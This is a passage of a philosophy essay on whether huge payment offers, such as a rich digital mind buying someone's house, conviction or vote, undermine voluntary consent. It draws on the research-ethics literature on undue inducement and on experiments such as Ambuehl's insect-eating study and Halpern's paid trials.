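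On this account, a larger offer cannot make Ana's acceptance non-voluntary. Let w be her well-being if she refuses, and let t be the level below which it would be unreasonable to expect her to live. Refusing is unacceptable if

w < t

and the price does not appear in this condition. Ana keeps the same house and savings whether she refuses $50 million or $1 billion. (This assumes that the offer itself does not make her life worse after she turns it down.) Colburn says directly that an option cannot become unacceptable just because another is so much better that it would be irrational to pass it up. Poverty or illness, however, can push w below t.

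Colburn thinks w should include the well-being of people whom the chooser cares about as she does about herself. Refusing is therefore unacceptable when Ana's child needs the treatment. But Ana may still be selling the house voluntarily, since she would have sold it for $50 million anyway. On Bornschein's reading of Olsaretti, a person is not forced into a choice she would also have made with acceptable alternatives. Someone who looks only at Ana's actual motive might disagree. If she signs thinking only of her child, she is acting because she has no acceptable alternative, whatever she would otherwise have done.

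The case is clearer if the buyer wants to remove one of Ana's convictions. Suppose she accepts $50 million for it only because her child is ill. Her choice is non-voluntary. Now suppose the buyer raises the price until she would accept even if her child were well. Henden and Bærøe point out that, on this account, someone who chooses an option because she likes it so much chooses voluntarily, even if her alternatives are terrible. So raising the offer can make a non-voluntary choice voluntary, but it can't make a voluntary choice non-voluntary.

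Colburn also wants to leave moral reasons out of the test. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning may think that rescue is his only morally acceptable option, but he surely saves the baby voluntarily and deserves praise for it. Colburn adds that someone who acts both from duty and to avoid a terrible loss acts voluntarily. This has an odd result for Ana, who presumably thinks she has a duty to save her child. If she gives up her conviction partly out of duty, Colburn would have to call her choice voluntary, but he would have to call the same choice non-voluntary if a parent with no sense of duty made it. Olsaretti rejects this part of his proposal and argues that the moral character of a person's options should affect whether they choose voluntarily.

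### The surgery objection

Wertheimer's patient with gangrene agrees to the amputation because she has no acceptable alternative, so on Olsaretti's account she agrees non-voluntarily. Wilkinson thinks such cases refute the view that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to invalidate consent. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* argues similarly that a desperate kidney seller can still give the sort of consent that permits someone to take the kidney.

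Olsaretti could reply that being responsible for a choice is different from giving someone permission. It might be wrong to deny an amputee disability support on the ground that she agreed to lose her leg, but right for the surgeon to treat her agreement as permission. Similarly, nobody should tell Ana that she has only herself to blame for losing her conviction, but it doesn't follow that somebody should have stopped her. This reply defends the definition but makes it less useful to anyone who wants to void the deal.

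Wilkinson thinks whether a desperate person's consent is valid depends on what caused the desperation. If an assailant threatens to kill a man unless he gives up a kidney, the man does not validly consent to the operation, even if the surgeon knows nothing of the threat. A cancer patient who agrees to unpleasant treatment does validly consent. Wilkinson thinks poverty can resemble the assailant's threat when a government causes it by knowingly failing in its duties.

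Frankfurt thought it made no difference to a person's freedom whether a danger came from someone else or from nature. He imagined a man at a fork in the road who knows that an enemy will start an avalanche if he goes left. In a second case, the man sees that going left will set off an avalanche naturally. Both times an irresistible desire to live makes him go right, and Frankfurt saw no reason to call him less free in one case than in the other. He and Wilkinson could both be right, because the man may be equally unfree in both cases even though he can complain that somebody wronged him only in the first.

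Even when consent is defective, blocking the bargain can make things worse. Radcliffe Richards imagines that kidnappers have taken a child, and the police stop the parents from agreeing to the kidnappers' terms because the parents' consent would be invalid. The kidnappers then shoot the child. In trying to protect the parents, the police removed their only tolerable option. Bornschein sees a similar danger in refusing to enforce contracts that people make because they have no acceptable alternative. People would have little reason to lend to the very poor, who would then find it harder to escape poverty.

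### Euvoluntary exchange

Michael Munger, a political scientist and economist, calls truly voluntary exchanges *euvoluntary*. In an ordinary voluntary exchange, neither side threatens the other with direct harm. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, add that an exchange is euvoluntary only if the stronger side lacks "unconscionable bargaining power". It has such power if the weaker side is in dire need and there is also a severe disparity between what the two sides would have without a deal.

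In their main example, a peasant's family is starving and a rich woman with kidney failure offers to buy one of his kidneys. She has a good alternative, because her husband is a compatible donor and has volunteered. The peasant's alternative is starvation, so the sale would not be euvoluntary. But she may lawfully take her husband's kidney instead and leave the peasant to starve. Guzmán and Munger think it would be paradoxical to forbid the sale out of concern for the peasant, since that would leave him with the outcome he likes least. They conclude that the sale is permissible if people may sell kidneys at all.

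Guzmán and Munger argue that the stronger side must not use its power to get a deal that the weaker side would reject in a fair negotiation, unless the stronger side would otherwise make a loss. To apply this rule, the stronger side should bargain as if the weaker side had a better alternative. They trace the idea to notes that John Locke made in 1695. Locke held that a ship with a spare anchor should sell it to a ship in distress for the price it would charge any other ship.

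Under this rule, the buyer does not abuse its power by paying $50 million for Ana's house when her child is ill. The sale is not euvoluntary, but she would have accepted the same terms if somebody else had paid for the treatment. But suppose she would want $200 million to have her conviction removed if the child were safe, and removing it is worth $1 billion to the buyer. The buyer may not take advantage of the illness to pay her only $50 million. If removing the conviction were worth only $120 million to the buyer, it could offer $120 million, since it would lose money by paying $200 million. The rule applies to the conviction only if convictions may be sold at all, because Guzmán and Munger's theory covers only goods that people can morally and legally trade.

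One would expect comfortable Ana's sale to be euvoluntary, because she is not in dire need. The formal version of the theory makes this less certain. If d_s and d_w are the values of what the stronger and weaker sides would have without a deal, the stronger side has unconscionable power when

d_s − d_w > T(d_w)

where T is a threshold that falls as the weaker side's situation gets worse. Guzmán and Munger leave its level to the reader's moral views. A radical egalitarian would set it at zero and find almost no exchange euvoluntary, while a radical libertarian would make it infinite and accept them all.

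If T is finite for someone as comfortable as Ana, a rich enough buyer will exceed it, and she will count as a victim of unconscionable power even though she needs nothing. People who think unconscionable power requires need would have to make T infinite above some level of comfort. The problem is less serious if d_s and d_w measure well-being, because a fortune may do little for a digital mind's well-being.

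### An income floor instead of a smaller offer

If the problem is that Ana has no acceptable alternative, cutting the offer to $5 million does not help her. Her child will still go untreated if she refuses, and she will have less money if she accepts. A better alternative would help her. According to Bornschein, Olsaretti favours market regulation and a publicly funded safety net. Where some digital minds are very rich, a natural form of safety net is an income floor that everyone receives whether or not they accept anybody's offer.

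The floor would have to cover more than ordinary living costs. Ana is $1.5 million short of the cost of her child's treatment, and payments of $2,000 a month would take more than 62 years to make up the difference. She needs health insurance or a very large lump-sum grant. The payments must also not depend on the buyer's goodwill, or the buyer could threaten to withhold them, as in the $5 million case.

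People would also have to believe that they could rely on the floor. In Colburn's example, a bank manager called Hilda opens a safe because she thinks a robber's empty gun is loaded. She could safely have refused, but her belief makes her act non-voluntary. Henden and Bærøe suggest that addicts who have repeatedly failed to give up heroin may wrongly conclude that they cannot, and so agree to a trial because they see no alternative. Somebody who wrongly expected the government to abolish the floor next year could accept a digital mind's offer for the same reason.

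Bornschein argues that a libertarian could accept Olsaretti's definition and still reject the floor, because the taxes that fund it are coercive. Olsaretti could answer that people who pay taxes from a sense of justice pay voluntarily. Bornschein replies that a state whose taxpayers all felt this way would not need penalties. His objection applies to taxes on a digital mind's fortune as much as to taxes on a human's wages, unless digital minds have a weaker claim to what they own. It does not apply if digital minds pay for the floor willingly.

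A floor would do much less about overpowering desires. The man who cannot decline fame may already be rich, and Ana already has more than most floors would give her. Greater security might reduce a craving for money that comes from fear of poverty, but it would not remove a craving for fame.

A smaller offer could sometimes work here, if the desire gets stronger as the sum gets larger. But it would leave everyone who would have welcomed the larger sum worse off. A more precise remedy would let people exclude themselves in advance, as some problem gamblers do by asking casinos to turn them away. Ana could register that she doesn't want to receive offers for her convictions, and buyers would have to respect that. She would then be acting on the desire she wants to act on, before the other one becomes too strong to resist.

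### Offers made for one person

A digital mind that knew enough about Ana might work out which offers she, in particular, cannot refuse. Predicting her choice would not alone take away her control. Anyone can predict that she will accept $50 million for a $400,000 house, and a good friend can predict which present she will like. She passes Saghai's test as long as she could easily refuse if she wanted to.

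The problem arises when the buyer looks for an offer that the seller will accept even though she thinks she should refuse it. Such an offer need not be large. An hour after a bad loss, a few thousand dollars might be enough for a gambler who is trying to stop. A cap on the size of offers would allow this one but forbid the $50 million that Ana is delighted to accept.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) discusses a related problem in medicine. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option by changing how the choice is presented. Philosophers often judge nudges by whether they are transparent, work through the person's reason and are easy to resist. Kiener argues that these conditions need so much modification that a single test is better: a nudge undermines consent if and only if the person who uses it cannot justify it to the patient.

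The same test works fairly well for tailored offers. The buyer could tell Ana that it had included a house by the sea because she had always wanted one. It could hardly justify an offer by telling her that it had chosen one she would be unable to refuse, however much she wanted to. Telling her this would not necessarily make her able to refuse, just as knowing that he is terrified of bees does not free Frankfurt's man from his fear.

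Frankfurt's avalanches suggest that the targeting explains what the buyer did wrong, but not why Ana is unfree. If a buyer made the same offer to everyone in the city and it happened to arouse a desire that she could not control, she would be no freer than if the offer had been chosen for her. Targeting could, however, make such cases far more common. Suppose that one person in a thousand cannot resist an offer of fame that they would rather refuse. A buyer that offered fame to 10,000 people would overpower about ten of them. If most people have some weakness of this kind, which nobody has shown, a buyer that could find each person's weakness might overpower thousands. A rule against using predictions about people's self-control to choose offers would address this more directly than a limit on the size of offers.

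The buyer could also use what it knows to estimate Ana's reservation price and offer her $400,001 for the house. She could easily refuse that offer, and if she complained, it would be about the price.

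## What does research ethics mean by undue inducement?

Even if Ana could easily refuse $50 million, the sum might cloud her judgement. Medical ethicists have argued about undue inducements of this kind for decades, because researchers often pay volunteers to take drugs or undergo procedures that may do them no good.

### The official definitions

In 1974, a US law created a national commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. The commission published its conclusions, known as the Belmont Report, in 1979. Under the report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*, consent is valid only if it is free of both coercion and undue influence. The commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm, and undue influence as offering "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward", or making some other overture,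 to get someone to comply.

The commission did not explain what makes a reward excessive, but said that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. Its two examples of undue influence are manipulating someone through a close relative who has power over them and threatening to withdraw health care to which someone is entitled. Neither involves money, and Wertheimer would count the second as coercion if the person had no reasonable alternative.

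US research rules adopted the commission's phrase. *45 CFR 46.116* (2019) requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider taking part, and to "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". It doesn't define either term.

The HHS office that oversees research on people used to advise, more specifically, that payment should not be so high that volunteers accept risks they would refuse without it. The office deleted that sentence in 2013 because, as HHS explained, several ethicists had pointed out that it would rule out almost any payment for risk. The same standard would also make most ordinary sales suspect. Ana would never give the buyer her house for nothing, so even $400,001 would lead her to do something she would otherwise refuse.

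The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) instead defines undue inducement by the person's own judgement. In Guideline 13 of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), it warns against paying volunteers so much that they take part "against their better judgment". On this definition, money may change someone's decision as long as they still think the decision is a good one.

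### Misjudging, concealing and forgetting one's values

People use "undue inducement" to mean several different worries. The most common is that a large sum makes people misjudge risk. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence this way, as a corruption of judgement rather than a kind of coercion. They find most incentives for volunteers innocuous.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin worried that paying research volunteers would encourage them to lie. Suppose a drug is safe for healthy people but dangerous for anyone with kidney disease. A volunteer with kidney disease who badly wants the payment may hide the illness, even if they understand the danger. The lie also spoils the study's results for everyone else.

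Anomaly and Savulescu (2019), in *Compensation for cures*, agree that this is a real problem, but they would use blood tests and registries of volunteers to address it, without cutting the payment. In 2019 an advisory committee to HHS also suggested that researchers pay the bonus for completing a study even to volunteers they remove for safety reasons, so that nobody gains by hiding a side effect. A digital mind that paid people to let it alter their brains would need similar precautions, since somebody who wanted $50 million might well keep quiet about a history of seizures.

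Macklin also suggested that an inducement may be undue if researchers could have recruited the same people for less. Ana would have sold her house for $400,001, so on this view nearly all of the $50 million is undue. Paying more than necessary may waste a research budget, but it doesn't seem to wrong the person who gets the money.

A third worry, described by the bioethicists Neal Dickert and Christine Grady, is that an incentive can be so attractive that people ignore their own values or preferences in order to take part. Ana may have always believed that nobody should sell a vote, but not think about that belief until after she has signed. Time to think before signing would help her. It might not help the reluctant volunteers Al and colleagues worry about, who already know that they don't want to take part.

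### Emanuel's argument

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thought that people made the charge of undue inducement far too often. Inducements are everywhere, and *Ethics in Health Care* quotes his remark that daily life would be "drastically different" if we prohibited them all as unethical. Employers, after all, pay people to do things they would not do for free. Emanuel held that an inducement is undue only if it meets four conditions:

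1. someone offers a person a good in return for doing something;
2. the good is so large that the offer is extremely compelling;
3. the offer leads the person to use poor judgement;
4. the person therefore takes on a serious risk of harm.

In most countries, researchers need approval from an independent review board before they can recruit anyone, and the board should reject a study if its risks are unreasonable. Emanuel concludes that volunteers in a properly approved study cannot meet the fourth condition, even if their reasoning about joining is very poor. Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, explain that if it is reasonable to join a study for little or no money, it must also be reasonable to join it for a lot. If a board approves a dangerous study by mistake, the board is at fault, and paying volunteers less would not make the study safer.

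The argument works well for typical volunteers but less well for unusual ones. A board decides whether the risks are reasonable for the kind of people researchers want to recruit, but HHS's advisory committee points out that the study may still be wrong for a particular individual. A small chance of numb fingers matters more to a professional violinist than to most people. Volunteers who conceal an illness also fall outside the group whose risks the board assessed, so Macklin's worry about lying still applies, although good screening would reduce it.

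The committee also rejected Emanuel's requirement that the person risk serious harm. It imagined two people considering the same reasonable study. One has asked about the risks, understands them and is still worried, but needs the money and decides to join. The other is desperate for money, doesn't want to hear about the risks and asks only where to sign. In the committee's view, the money unduly influences only the second volunteer, even if the study turns out to be harmless.

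The committee's reason is that researchers have a duty to help volunteers reach a reasoned decision. It would therefore improve the consent process before lowering the payment. Researchers can go through the consent form with volunteers in person, ask them to explain the study in their own words, impose a waiting period, and give extra support to anyone who says they have "no choice". These measures could help the second volunteer decide more like the first.

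Grady was more suspicious of the money itself. She would not have allowed large payments meant simply to entice people or to make up for risk, because they can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". Anomaly and Savulescu answer with the example of a trial that carries a 10% chance of death, which few people will join for $10,000. They ask how a board could know whether another $5,000 would make someone less able to weigh the risk. Board members know much less about a volunteer's life than the volunteer does, and they may impose their own preferences.

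This is a good reason not to let boards set prices by guesswork, but it doesn't show that large sums leave people's judgement intact. That is a question for experiments, and those done so far lend little support to Grady's fear.

Al and colleagues object to Emanuel's comparison with ordinary work. They argue that most jobs require a skill, while a trial mainly requires people to let others use their bodies to test something. People have a special interest in deciding what happens to their bodies, and the public might stop trusting medical research if volunteers took part reluctantly. So it may be acceptable for people to go to work against their will, but not to enter a trial that way. This argument doesn't apply to the sale of Ana's house, but it applies strongly to the sale of a conviction, because a change to her mind would be more intimate than almost any drug trial.

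### Paying people to catch a disease

In a *challenge study*, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Edward Jenner carried out an early one in 1796, when he gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox. A modern challenge study can test a vaccine on fewer than 100 people, where an ordinary field trial may need thousands. But the volunteers often get no medical benefit, so money may be one of their main reasons to join.

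Grimwade and colleagues collected payment details from 25 challenge studies. Total payments ranged from nothing to £3,393 and averaged about £1,326. Two studies that used the same pathogen in poorer countries paid £15.36 and £38.50 a day. None of the experts who supplied the figures thought their own study had paid too much, and four thought it had paid too little.

Grimwade and colleagues also surveyed 264 members of the British public. About 72% agreed that large payments could impair volunteers' judgement, but about 92% wanted the payment to reflect the risk. Only 28% of the 36 experts in the survey agreed with paying for risk. A survey cannot settle what is ethical, but this one shows that people can worry about impaired judgement without wanting low payments.

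Grimwade and colleagues propose paying volunteers a basic hourly wage plus an amount for the risk. That amount could be based on what a society is willing to spend to prevent one death. If that sum were £2 million, a one-in-10,000 risk of death would add £200 to the payment. They argue that low pay is the greater danger, because it exploits people doing risky and valuable work.

Anomaly and Savulescu go further and would let researchers pay any amount. They argue that if someone may do a thing for free, they may do it for any sum, provided that volunteers understand the risks, the study is worth doing, and researchers protect outsiders from infection. They compare the volunteers to coal miners and skyscraper builders, whom we allow to earn extra for dangerous work.

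All this depends on boards being able to recognise an unreasonable risk. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists, but found no agreed upper limit on the risk that a healthy volunteer may take. Some writers propose no limit, while others would use the risks of firefighting or donating a kidney as a guide. Anomaly and Savulescu also doubt that experts can establish the right level. This is a problem for their argument, because if boards can't tell which risks are unreasonable, we can't assume that they have removed those risks before anyone discusses payment.

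The safety record of modern challenge studies is reassuring, but it may be incomplete. Grimwade and colleagues count only four serious adverse events and take this as a sign that boards are doing their job reasonably well. Jamrozik and Selgelid agree that lasting harm is extremely rare, but warn that researchers may not publish every case. One scientist told them of an unpublished case in which a volunteer apparently developed arthritis after an infection. In another study, some volunteers unexpectedly relapsed with malaria after treatment, so boards can misjudge risks even with a disease that doctors have studied for a century.

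Critics of large payments also worry about who takes the risks. According to Al and colleagues, healthy people who volunteer repeatedly for research come mainly from poorer groups, and higher payments might attract even more poor people before they attracted any rich ones. Anomaly and Savulescu fear instead that a low limit would leave only the very poor willing to take part. If a digital mind offered $5,000 for a conviction, it would probably hear mostly from people who needed the money. An offer of $50 million would tempt plenty of comfortable people too, so the largest offers might spread the burden more evenly than modest ones.

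### What Ana would accept with a clear head

Under the definition that Emanuel uses, and that CIOMS uses in a simpler form, *an offer that a person would accept with clear judgement cannot be an undue inducement, however large it is*. The money may excite her, but it hasn't led her to accept an offer she would have rejected if she were thinking clearly.

Let r be Ana's reservation price for something after careful thought, and let m be her reservation price in her excited state. An offer of p can be an undue inducement only if

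m ≤ p < r

so that she says yes now but would say no with a clear head. For the house, r is $400,000. The $50 million is far above that, so it passes easily. To turn the sale into a mistake, Ana would have to have overlooked something about her house that was worth more than $49.6 million to her. She would also pass in the hardship variant, because her child's illness gives her another good reason to sell.

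HHS's advisory committee might still object if Ana signed the contract without reading it. But the committee accepted that people are free to make snap decisions outside research, such as when they take a job or buy something. Any duty Ana had to think harder about selling her house would be to herself or her family, and the buyer has not wronged her by offering a price that makes the decision easy.

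Suppose that, after careful thought, the seller would accept no less than $200 million to have a conviction removed from her mind. If the buyer offers $50 million and she is so excited that she agrees, the offer is an undue inducement. The buyer could correct this by offering more. At $250 million, she would also agree with a clear head, even if the larger sum excited her more. The usual advice to reduce the payment works only if the new offer is so low that she would refuse it.

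Some convictions may have no such price. If Ana would refuse any sum on reflection, r is infinite. Any offer she accepts because her judgement is clouded is then an undue inducement, and raising the price could only make things worse.

It may be hard to tell which of these cases is the real one. Ana cannot easily work out her clear-headed price while someone is offering her $50 million. Anything she said about selling convictions before she had an offer is better evidence, but people can have good reasons to change their minds. She may have said "never" because she hadn't considered how many sick children she could help with the money. The committee's waiting period and conversations with trusted friends would help her tell a good reason from an excuse. The committee also recommends asking volunteers how their present interests might conflict with their future ones, which would be especially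 useful before a change she couldn't undo.

Most of the harm from the sale of Ana's vote would fall on other people. She might think it over for a year, decide that she cares little about politics, and sell. On Emanuel's conditions this would not be an undue inducement, since she used her judgement and ran no serious risk herself. HHS's committee began with a wider definition, which covers bad decisions that seriously conflict with a person's *obligations* as well as her interests. If Ana forgot her obligations to other citizens but would have remembered them with a clear head, the buyer's money may have unduly influenced her. If she remembered them and sold anyway, the objection must be that votes should not be for sale at any price. Anomaly and Savulescu could agree, because their principle allows payment only for things that people may do for free, and perhaps nobody may give away lifelong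 control of their vote.

The timing of the payment would matter too. Research volunteers may leave a study whenever they like, and the committee regards this right as a check on mistakes by the volunteer or the board. It recommends paying volunteers in proportion to the time they have completed, and it would consider limiting completion bonuses in especially risky studies. If Ana expected to vote in twenty more elections, the buyer could pay her $2.5 million after each one and let her stop at any time. If it withheld the whole $50 million until the last election, she would have a strong reason to continue long after she came to regret the deal. No payment schedule could protect her in this way once the buyer had removed one of her convictions.

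### When no board has reviewed the offer

Emanuel's argument assumes that a review board has already rejected unreasonable risks. A digital mind that approached Ana privately might not have had its offer reviewed by anyone. HHS's committee warned that payments may be more worrying outside research, where there may be no independent assessment of the activity and no one to support the person's decision. Anomaly and Savulescu also concede that large payments can have objectionable consequences without the right regulations, so their defence of unlimited payment does not automatically extend to a private offer for part of someone's mind.

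The lack of a board matters little when Ana sells her house. People have sold houses for centuries, she can hire a lawyer, and she would have a very large margin for error. It matters more if she sells a conviction by having her mind altered, because the first person to do so would have no earlier sellers to ask. The buyer might be the only one who understood the procedure, and even an honest buyer could be wrong about its effects.

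Requiring independent review of such offers is an obvious solution, but reviewers could not easily use a research board's methods. As HHS noted when it changed its guidance, boards should not treat payment as offsetting risk. They approve a study because the medical benefits to volunteers and the value of the knowledge to society justify the risks. If a reviewer likewise ignored the $50 million Ana would get for her house, she would seem to be giving it away.

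So a reviewer of private offers would have to count the money, but then Emanuel's conclusion no longer follows. He could say that a study that is reasonable without payment remains reasonable with it, but Ana's bargain is reasonable only because of the payment. A reviewer who counts $50 million as a benefit may also approve a very large risk for it.

One solution would be for the reviewer to forbid a few harms that money can't compensate for, such as a serious chance of dementia or the loss of the ability to form one's own opinions. The reviewer would then check that Ana understood the change and had had time to think about it, and leave the price to her. Checking for the forbidden harms would take a few minutes for a house sale, but it might take years of research for a change to her mind, and the reviewer might have to refuse permission until somebody had done that research.

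The reviewer would also have to be independent of the buyer, which could be difficult when the buyer is rich enough to employ everyone who understands the procedure. A public body could charge all such buyers a fee and choose the experts itself. Until such a body exists, the buyer could at least give Ana a year to decide and pay for advisers she chooses, whether or not she accepts the offer. If it insisted on an answer by midnight, she would have good reason to suspect that it did not want her to think clearly.

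## Do large payments make people judge worse?

The fear that large payments make people judge worse combines two claims. One is that a large payment changes how people think about an offer, perhaps by making them look for reasons to accept it. The other is that this change harms them, so that an arrangement that is acceptable when the payment is small becomes unacceptable when it is large. The first claim could be true and the second false, because someone who looks for reasons to accept a good offer may well find good ones.

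Much of the early research relied on what people said they would do in imaginary medical trials. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024), by the University of Zurich economist Sandro Ambuehl, instead used decisions that people had to carry out. Modest sums suited the test because an offer so large that any clear-headed person would take it cannot be an undue inducement.

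### Paying students to eat insects

In 2015, Ambuehl offered 671 students at three American universities money to eat whole insects, including crickets, mealworms and silkworm pupae. Most had never eaten an insect, and some refused even to touch the containers. He offered each student either $3 or $30, chosen at random. The students knew both amounts and knew the choice was random, so the $30 offer gave them no reason to think the insects were especially nasty.

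Then 400 of the students chose between two six-minute videos, one on why they might want to try eating insects and one on why they might not. They could not watch both. The other 271 saw no video. After reading a short description of each kind of insect, every student had to decide whether to eat it for the promised sum.

The larger payment made students more likely to choose the encouraging video, with 88.7% choosing it at $30 compared with 81.2% at $3. The larger payment also raised acceptance from 38% to 71% among students who could watch a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who could not. The videos may therefore have increased the payment's effect, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

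To find out who had made a mistake, Ambuehl measured the students' reservation prices after making them look at, touch and smell each kind of insect. For each kind, they went through a list of sums from $1 to $60 and marked the lowest for which they would eat it. At the end, a computer picked one of each student's decisions at random and the student had to honour it. Students therefore had a reason to name their true price, since too low a price could mean eating an insect for too little money and too high a price could mean missing a payment they would have liked.

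If p is the payment and r is the price a student named after handling the insects, the student's surplus from accepting is

p − r

A student who agreed to eat mealworms for $30 and then found she would need $45 to do it had a surplus of −$15. Ambuehl counted every refusal as zero, so this measure misses mistaken refusals.

About a fifth of all choices had a negative surplus at $3, compared with just under a tenth at $30. The losses were no larger at $30, and the gains were much larger. The higher payment made students more interested in encouragement, but it also gave them $27 more to make up for an unpleasant surprise.

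These prices may be unreliable. Psychologists have found that people's estimates can shift towards a number they have just heard, an effect called *anchoring*. A student who had been thinking about $30 might name a different price from one who had been thinking about $3, even if both disliked mealworms equally. The videos might also have changed the prices.

To correct for both possibilities, Ambuehl used the students who had been offered $3 and had seen no video as a baseline group. He ranked the students in each other group by the price they had named, then replaced each price with the one at the same rank in the baseline group. He kept everyone's decision to accept or refuse. After this correction, raising the payment to $30 increased both the students' losses and their gains. The fall in regretted choices therefore cannot show whether the larger payment did harm.

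### Would it have helped to cap the payment?

One regulator might accept some losses for the sake of larger gains, while another might care much more about the people who lose. Ambuehl wanted a test that would work for both. Let G be the students' total gains at some payment, L their total losses, and k the number of dollars of gain needed to make up for one dollar of loss. The regulator should allow the transaction if G is greater than kL.

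A cap of $3 makes sense only if the transaction is acceptable at $3 and unacceptable at $30. Some value of k would have to satisfy

G₃₀ / L₃₀ < k < G₃ / L₃

so gains would have to be larger relative to losses at the low payment than at the high one. Ambuehl expresses the weight on losses on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted into these ratios, his results are:

| Version of the analysis | Gains per dollar of loss at $30 | Gains per dollar of loss at $3 |
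|---|---|---|
| Prices as students named them | 10.8 | 0.22 |
| Corrected for anchoring and the videos | 4.0 | 0 |
| Corrected for random error in the prices | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Both corrections | 1.6 | 0 |

In every version the ratio is higher at $30, so no weight on losses would justify allowing the transaction at $3 but forbidding it at $30. A regulator who gives a dollar of loss the same weight as ten dollars of gain should allow the $30 offer on the uncorrected figures and forbid it on the others. But that regulator should also forbid the $3 offer.

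The low payment does so badly because the cap limits what people can gain but leaves most of the possible loss. Someone who eats a cricket for $3 can hardly gain more than $3, but may find the experience much worse than expected.

With both corrections, the figures also show enough harm that a regulator who gave losses twice the weight of gains would ban the transaction even at $30. Ambuehl's result is therefore evidence against a cap on payments specifically, and someone very worried about the people who lose out could use it to argue for a ban.

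### Bold and cautious advisers

In the insect experiment, Ambuehl judged a decision by how it looked afterwards. But a sensible decision can turn out badly, so he ran a second experiment that judged people by what they could have known at the time. It had 406 participants in Germany, 58 in the main version and 348 in later variations.

Each of the 58 participants started a round with €110 and could accept a payment of €20, €30, €70 or €80 for running a 50% risk of losing €100. In some rounds they kept the payment even if they lost the €100, and in others they forfeited it. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisers, whose error rates they knew:

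- The Bold Adviser always recommended accepting if there would be no loss, and also did so half the time when there would be one.
- The Cautious Adviser always recommended refusing if there would be a loss, and also did so half the time when there would be none.

Participants chose the Bold Adviser 29.7% of the time when the payment was €30 or less and 47.4% of the time when it was €70 or more. As with the insect videos, people who expected more money looked for more encouragement.

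This can be perfectly rational. Suppose a participant always follows the adviser and keeps the payment even after a loss. The Bold Adviser recommends accepting in three rounds out of four, and one of those three brings a loss. The Cautious Adviser recommends accepting in only one round out of four, but that round is safe. If m is the payment, the average result per round is

0.75m − €25 with the Bold Adviser, and 0.25m with the Cautious Adviser.

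When the pay is €30, the Bold Adviser costs the participant €2.50 a round on average, while the Cautious Adviser earns them €7.50. At €80, the Bold Adviser earns them €35 and the Cautious Adviser only €20. The two are equally good at €50. As the pay rises, turning down a good risk becomes a more expensive mistake than accepting a bad one, so a rational person chooses the Cautious Adviser below €50 and the Bold Adviser above it.

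The same reasoning does not justify every decision to follow the Bold Adviser. In rounds where a loss also cost participants their payment, the two advisers would have been equally good only at a payment of €100, which was more than anyone received. At €80, following the Bold Adviser earned €15 on average, while following the Cautious Adviser earned €20 with no risk of loss.

There was also direct evidence that larger payments made people too optimistic. After hearing the advice, participants estimated their chance of avoiding the loss. Their estimates should have averaged 50% whatever they were paid, because the payment did not affect the risk. The average was 48.9% at the lower payments and 56.6% at the higher ones.

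To find out whether this optimism hurt them, Ambuehl later offered the same participants lotteries with the odds stated. For example, when the Bold Adviser recommends accepting, the chance of avoiding the loss is two-thirds. A participant who had accepted €80 on that advice, in a round where a loss also meant forfeiting the payment, was now offered a two-thirds chance of winning €80 and a one-third chance of losing €100. If they would pay to avoid this lottery, their earlier decision had been a mistake, and the amount they would pay measured how bad it was.

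Participants made mistakes in just under 20% of decisions at the lower payments, and slightly more at the higher ones. But the gains from good decisions increased much more. In rounds where participants kept the payment after a loss, their gains rose from 0.8 times their losses at €20 to about 4.5 times at €80. In rounds where they could forfeit the payment, the ratio rose from 0.6 to 1.5, though this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). The estimates did not support a cap on payments in either case.

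The 348 participants in the variations played for smaller stakes, with a possible loss of €6. Some were paid at once but would suffer any loss three months later. Others faced a 20% or 80% risk of loss instead of 50%. A few of these changes led to more mistakes, but not by much more at high payments than at low ones. In a separate experiment, Ambuehl let people search through a large amount of information, and those offered more money worked harder to find out whether they should accept.

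### Payments in real medical trials

Eating insects is not much like joining a medical trial. The physician Scott Halpern and his colleagues studied trials more directly in a survey, published in 2004, of patients' willingness to join a hypothetical trial for different payments. Al and colleagues accept the survey as evidence that money does not change how people perceive risk, though they want to limit incentives for other reasons. But patients lost nothing if they answered carelessly, and they might have felt differently with a consent form and real money in front of them.

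In a study published in 2021, Halpern and colleagues dealt with this weakness by adding randomised payments to two real trials. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a method of getting hospital patients to walk more. Eligible patients were deciding whether to join an actual trial, and they received the money if they joined.

| Trial | Payment offered | Patients who agreed to join |
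|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 patients) | $0 | 21.8% |
| | $200 | 35.9% |
| | $500 | 47.1% |
| Walking (642 patients) | $0 | 45.4% |
| | $100 | 48.1% |
| | $300 | 43.0% |

The researchers also asked patients to rate the risk of taking part on a ten-point scale. People who see more risk are normally less willing to join. If money makes them overlook risk, this difference should shrink as the payment rises. Halpern and colleagues tested for that by comparing the payment's effect on patients who perceived different levels of risk. A ratio above 1 would mean that extra money had more effect on patients who thought the trial riskier. The upper confidence limits were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial, both low enough to rule out an effect of the size the researchers had decided in advance would be concerning.

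Patients offered more money also spent about as long reading about the risks, understood the trial about as well, and felt no more coerced. The smoking trial is better evidence than the walking trial because the money more than doubled the number of people who joined. In the walking trial, the money had no clear effect on people's decisions, so it had little chance to lead them into bad ones.

According to MDedge's *Study finds paying people to participate in clinical trials is not unethical*, a commentary published with the results objected that ethicists do not agree on what undue inducement is and that Halpern and colleagues had tested only their own definition. The objection is fair, because a question about risk would not reveal, for example, that someone had forgotten their own values. Halpern drew a limited conclusion, telling The Hospitalist that the study should end worries about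 "moderate incentives in low-risk trials".

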